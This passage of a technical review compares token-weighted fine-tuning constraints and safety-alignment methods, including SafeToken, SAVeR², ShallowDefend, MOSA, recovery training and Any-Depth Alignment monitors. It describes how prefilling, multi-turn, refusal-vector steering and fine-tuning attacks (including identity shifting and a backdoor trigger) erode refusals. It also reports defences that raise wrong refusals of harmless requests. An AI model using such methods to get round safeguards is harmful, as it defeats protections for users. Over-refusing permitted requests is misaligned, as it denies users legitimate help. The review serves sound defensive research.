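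On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SPFT averaged 42.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.7% for PriFT, 35.9% for DFT and 33.9% for ordinary SFT. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the simpler PriFT scored slightly higher than SPFT, at 48.6% against 47.8%. Ordinary SFT reduced that model's accuracy from 42.7% to 36.4%. Giving less weight to unlikely tokens prevented this drop, whether or not the weighting used the answer.

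A model can drift from the reference even at tokens left out of the loss. In *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose EKSFT, which ranks the training tokens in each batch by entropy and by KL divergence from the reference, then removes the top share of each ranking from the ordinary loss. They found that the model's predictions at the removed tokens kept drifting from the reference and losing entropy, the same weakness noted earlier in the five-token mask from the TOSS experiments. EKSFT therefore adds a KL penalty and a reward for higher entropy at those tokens.

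Liu and colleagues designed EKSFT to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which depends on varied attempts. After training on 3,000 worked solutions, Qwen3-4B solved 41.7% of competition problems in a single attempt with EKSFT and 41.0% with ordinary SFT. Over 32 attempts, it solved 68.4% of the problems at least once with EKSFT, compared with 63.3% for ordinary SFT. Most of the benefit was in the variety of the attempts. Reinforcement learning also gave better results when it started from the EKSFT model.

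### Entropy compared with position

The table shows which tokens each method restricts most or trains least. For the first two preference methods, it follows the researchers' own descriptions.

| Method | Tokens restricted most or trained least |
|---|---|
| Prioritised KL | Those the reference is sure of |
| Archer and SENT | Those the current policy is sure of |
| Se-DPO | Those with little implied reward or an uncertain reference |
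| Attention-weighted DPO | Those that most influence a judgement of quality |
| Temporal-decay DPO | Early ones |
| SPFT | Those the starting model finds unlikely given the answer |
| EKSFT | Uncertain ones and those that have already drifted |

Part of the disagreement comes from the training data. In reinforcement learning, weakening the constraint at uncertain tokens lets the model learn from the rewards its own choices receive. In SFT, the text shows only one option, and copying it at an uncertain token removes alternatives that may have been just as good.

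Entropy seems to identify much of what reinforcement learning needs to change. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training only on the most uncertain fifth of tokens scored 65.0% with Qwen3-4B and 65.3% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 61.6% and 63.3% for GRPO on all tokens. This fits the finding that RLVR changes few next-token distributions and mostly promotes options the base model already ranked high. Without a control trained on a random fifth of tokens or the first fifth of each response, the result doesn't show that entropy is a better guide than position.

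Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, argue that entropy is a poor guide for choosing tokens, because very different distributions can have the same entropy. For example, an even choice between "so" and "thus" has the same entropy as one between "Sorry" and "Sure". Their method, ICT, trains on the 10% of tokens whose next-token distribution differs most from the response's average distribution. These can include a near-certain "cannot", which a rule that picks high-entropy tokens would skip.

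Across three Qwen2.5 models and seven benchmarks, ICT raised the share of problems solved within four attempts by an average of 4.4% over GRPO, which trains on every token, and 5.0% over training on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens. Selecting tokens by entropy was therefore slightly worse than training on all of them in these tests, contrary to the results with Qwen3.

The addition experiment can't separate the effect of entropy from that of position, because every solution has the same layout. The decisive commas always come after the seventh digit of a copied number, so a schedule that relaxed the penalty at those places would have worked too. In free text, early tokens often have high entropy because a model has several plausible ways to begin. To separate the two effects, a trainer could adapt CPPO's shuffled control and assign one fixed set of thresholds to each response's tokens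 by position in one run, by the reference's entropy in another, and at random in a third. Measuring refusals as well as mathematics scores would then show whether the same ordering suits both.

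## Models and tasks in which the decisive tokens come later

A tight constraint on the first few tokens protects refusals only if those tokens determine whether the model refuses. In Llama-2-7B-Chat they mostly do, because nearly every refusal begins with the same few words. But a reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and some defences have a model write out a safety decision before its reply. A diffusion language model can fill in the middle of a response before the beginning.

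### Reasoning models open the same way whether or not they refuse

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, looked for the point at which reasoning models stop refusing. They paired three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. They extracted a refusal vector, a direction in the activations associated with refusing, from each layer of the ordinary models. The vectors also worked in the reasoning models. Steering the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model along them cut the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 45% to 21%, and steering it the opposite way raised the rate to 75%.

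The strength of the refusal signal at token t is the average, over the L layers, of the product of the activation h and the refusal vector v:

Sₜ = (1/L) Σ hₗ,ₜ · vₗ.

While reading a harmful request, the reasoning models had a signal fairly similar to their partners', but it dropped sharply at the first token they generated. Relative to the average signal strength, the gap between partners widened by 189% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 100% for the 14-billion one, and only 20% for the 7-billion one. The 8-billion-parameter model's signal also fell when it began answering harmless requests, so part of the drop may accompany the start of reasoning regardless of the request.

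Yang and colleagues tested whether the opening affects safety by forcing two of the models to begin their reasoning with a given phrase. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on StrongREJECT.

| Intervention at the first token | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| "Think safety first." | 27.8% | 8.3% |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 24.6% | 10.5% |
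| Adding the refusal vectors | 15.0% | 7.4% |

One word was enough to redirect most of the harmful responses. But every phrase mentioned safety, so the test can't separate the effect of the word from that of displacing the usual opening.

These results support steering the opening of the reasoning, which is different from holding it near a reference. Most of the models' responses to harmful requests began with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in a refusal. A tight constraint on the first token would therefore preserve "Okay", from which we can predict almost nothing about the rest of the response. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same constraint preserves the start of a refusal, "I cannot".

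Yang and colleagues' remedy, SafeToken, adds one trained token between the request and the response and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It cut the ASR on StrongREJECT to 4.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model. A token trained the same way but placed before the request left both models slightly or clearly less safe than no token at all. But SafeToken also made the smaller model wrongly refuse 37.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 13.2%.

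### Safe answers after poor reasoning

A reasoning model can also reach a safe answer without recognising the danger in its reasoning. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored the reasoning and the answer separately on the Beyond Safe Answers benchmark. A low reasoning score doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning contains harmful text, because the benchmark also tests whether the model recognises the risk.

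| Model | Reasoning score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.6% | 71.8% |
| The same, after GRPO with one safety reward | 27.3% | 98.8% |
| The same, after SAVeR² | 77.9% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 38.0% | 94.6% |
| The same, after SAVeR² | 73.0% | 98.8% |

GRPO with a single reward made almost all the answers safe and hardly improved the reasoning. In many of these responses, the visible reasoning can't have made the answer safe. The model may have decided to answer safely when it began the answer, which in some cases was thousands of tokens into the response, or it may have relied on something it never wrote down.

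SAVeR² rewards the reasoning directly. After SFT on 100 examples, it runs GRPO with four rewards, given for assessing the request's safety in the reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and giving a useful answer. Sun and colleagues then measured the KL divergence from the base model at each token. On safety data, it stayed high throughout the response instead of fading after the first few tokens, while on general data it stayed low.

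The lasting divergence is consistent with the rewards, which apply to the entire response. It doesn't show that the later tokens decide safety, since teaching a model to write its reasoning in a new format would also produce lasting divergence. Low divergence on general data didn't rule out damage either. The 7-billion-parameter model kept its mathematics scores but fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a loss of about ten of the benchmark's 166 programming problems.

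SAVeR² also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 4.7% to 47.7% when its training data included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Adding such requests reduced the rate to 22.3% but lowered safety by about three points.

If a company fine-tunes such a model on its own data, a strong constraint on the first five tokens would cover only the start of the reasoning. Reasoning models mark where the answer begins, so the company could start a second window there, which might preserve the refusal. The safety assessment would still fall between the two windows, where the constraint is weak.

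### A decision the model writes down

In a multi-turn attack, the user spreads a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. To defend against this, *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write two lines before every reply. One assesses what the user really wants, and the other gives a decision, COMPLY or REFUSE. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model if its decision in the last turn matches the conversation's known label and a reply follows. A second version uses a classifier to judge the reply and adds a third option, redirecting the user to something safe.

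The table gives results for the version without a classifier. The safe rate is an average over five sets of multi-turn attacks, and XSB is a set of harmless requests that tests for unnecessary refusals.

| Model | Safe rate | Wrongly refused, XSB |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| With the two-line prompt | 66.3% | 33.8% |
| With the prompt and training | 90.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 15.6% |
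| With the two-line prompt | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| With the prompt and training | 93.4% | 56.8% |

Training made both models much safer, but they then refused more than half of the XSB requests. Attacks written by people remained the hardest to resist, and Llama's safe rate against them rose only from 38.0% to 58.5%.

Ma and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained and untrained models' next-token distributions given the same prompt. They measured it on the untrained model's ordinary replies, which contain neither an assessment nor a decision. The divergence was spread over the positions where the trained model usually gives its assessment, peaked near where it usually gives its decision, and then faded. Because the replies contain no decision, the peak doesn't measure how far training changed the choice between REFUSE and COMPLY.

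The interventions are better evidence. On 104 attack conversations, forcing the untrained models to write REFUSE made every reply safe, and forcing them to write COMPLY removed most of that safety. The trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones even after a forced COMPLY, so training had changed the replies as well as the label. Leaving the decision line out of the format did more damage than any other change tested, and leaving out the assessment did much less.

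The protection still has limited depth. When Ma and colleagues forced REFUSE and then supplied the beginning of a harmful reply, a few tokens of that reply undid most of the untrained models' safety. Training helped Llama resist longer harmful beginnings but gave Qwen3 little extra resistance.

This is a case for protecting an early passage rather than a fixed number of tokens, because the assessment varies in length and the decision has no fixed position. The label has a known form, so a trainer could find it in each response and apply the strongest constraint there. Placing the constraint by content would also leave the harmless wording of the assessment free to change.

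### Diffusion models can commit to the middle first

A diffusion language model starts with a response made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, and it can use the tokens already in place on both sides of a blank. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) tested how this affects safety in LLaDA-8B-Instruct.

One experiment used 100 harmful questions and fixed a phrase in each response before the model filled in the rest. The phrase was either an agreement at the first token, such as "Sure, here is", or a continuation at token 40, 80, 120 or 160, such as "The next step is". Responses were harmful more often when the phrase was placed later. After an agreement at the start, the model often reverted to a refusal. With a phrase in the middle, it might begin with a refusal but then return to the request so that the text fitted the phrase.

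The first position is hard to compare with the others because its phrases were different. But attacks also became more successful from token 40 to token 160, where the phrases came from the same set, so wording can't explain the whole trend.

An attacker who can only write prompts has trouble exploiting this. Xie and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would make LLaDA produce a chosen phrase. The search succeeded for 33% of the questions when the phrase had to appear at the first token, but only 2% when it had to appear at the thirtieth. They attribute the difference to the order in which LLaDA writes. The model could fill in blanks anywhere, but in practice it wrote roughly from left to right. When it wrote 128 tokens in 32 steps, the average position of the new tokens rose almost in a straight line.

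The MOSA defence uses reinforcement learning to make a refusal likely somewhere between tokens 20 and 60. Each refusal ends with a marker that stops the response, which limits the harm if an attacker controls the opening. A KL penalty towards the original model preserves its other abilities. MOSA reportedly resisted attacks better than the same training aimed at the first tokens.

An early token in an ordinary language model affects all later ones because the model writes in order. A diffusion model can fill in tokens out of order, and each token affects whatever is still blank, so its influence depends on when the model fills it in. For a divergence constraint, weighting tokens by writing step would reflect this influence better than weighting them by position in the text, although the two would nearly coincide for LLaDA. Xie and colleagues' attackers could only send prompts, so the experiments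 don't show where harmful fine-tuning would change a diffusion model most.

### Teaching a model to recover

Instead of guarding the opening, a developer can make it matter less. Qi and colleagues did this with the recovery examples described earlier, in which a refusal follows the first k tokens of a harmful answer. In full, their loss is

0.2 × E[−ln π(refusal | harmful request, first k harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × E[−ln π(original answer | ordinary request)].

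The model produced the original answers before this training, so the second term is, up to a constant, roughly a forward KL towards the original model on ordinary requests, with equal weight on every token.

A small example shows why recovery training helps. Suppose a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and the rest of the answer, given that token, a probability of 0.9, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009. If fine-tuning raises the first token's probability to 0.5, the whole answer's probability rises to 0.45. If recovery training had already cut the rest's probability to 0.05, and fine-tuning did not change it, the whole answer's probability would be only 0.025.

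This training made Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety deeper with little loss of usefulness, and it also helped against attacks that don't supply the opening of the response. When an attacker used an automated search for prompt endings that elicit harmful responses, the ASR on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. When an attacker tried many sampling settings and kept the worst response, the ASR on HEx-PHI fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

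Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the recovery-trained model with and without their constraint on the opening tokens. All runs in the table used warm-up.

| Training data, ASR | Original model, ordinary SFT | Recovery-trained, ordinary SFT | Original model, constrained | Recovery-trained, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 89.4% | 51.5% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Identity shifting | 44.8% | 37.0% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
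| Backdoor with trigger | 80.5% | 83.6% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Samsum | 3.8% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| SQL | 3.3% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

Recovery training alone was a weak defence against deliberate attacks, and adding the constraint made the defence far stronger. When a model already had the constraint, adding recovery training improved its resistance to identity shifting but slightly reduced its resistance to the other two attacks.

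On harmless data, recovery training alone kept the ASR low. Even without warm-up, the ASR after training on Samsum was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. Accuracy on GSM8K was 42.0% without the constraint and 36.5% with it. A developer who trusts the data therefore has little reason to add the constraint to a model that has learned to recover.

These tests let the model write its own opening, so they don't show whether the ability to recover survives fine-tuning. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Any-Depth Alignment*, using Gemma-2-9B after the same kind of recovery training. When 100 harmful tokens were supplied as the opening, the model refused to continue 90% of the time. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, it refused 10% of the time.

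Constrained SFT would probably do little to prevent that loss. Its strong coefficients cover only the first five tokens, while the behaviour to preserve appears after dozens of harmful tokens. The further into a response a model's safety training extends, the less of it a constraint on the opening tokens can protect. Some fine-tuning attacks also get past protection of the opening tokens.

### Checking the response as the model writes it

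Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that works during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. A chat model's input contains markers that open the assistant's turn, and safety training teaches the model to begin a refusal immediately after them when a request is harmful. Inserting these markers again in the middle of a harmful response often makes the model refuse at that point.

Any-Depth Alignment comes in two versions. The first copies the unfinished response at regular intervals, adds the markers to the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, this version stops the original response. Otherwise, it discards the copy. The second version reads the model's internal activations at the inserted markers, without generating any text, and passes them to a linear classifier trained on harmful and harmless conversations.

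The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused to continue after 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Method | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Asking the model to judge its own response | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Inserted markers, with a short continuation | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Inserted markers, with the classifier | 100.0% | 99.7% |

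After the model was fine-tuned for 1,000 steps on Alpaca, the classifier still detected more than 99% of harmful responses at a depth of 100 tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it detected about 90%. The model had largely stopped refusing, but its activations still distinguished harmful text from harmless text. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' reasoning models recognised a harmful request while reading it but did not act on that recognition. A model can therefore still recognise harm after its outputs have diverged greatly from the reference model's.

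Each check with the classifier takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the response is. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of the XSTest requests, though this doesn't count refusals the model makes on its own. A few harmful tokens can reach the user before a check stops the response, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can turn the checks off. Like constrained SFT, the method therefore suits companies that keep control of the model, and they could use both.

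Such checks may be particularly useful for agents that act through tools, because the harmful step may be a single command or payment after hundreds of harmless tokens. Constrained SFT only weakly restricts tokens that late in a response, so it would hardly slow a model in learning a harmful command. Zhang and colleagues suggest inserting the markers just before each action, so that the check happens when harm is possible, but they leave this to future work.
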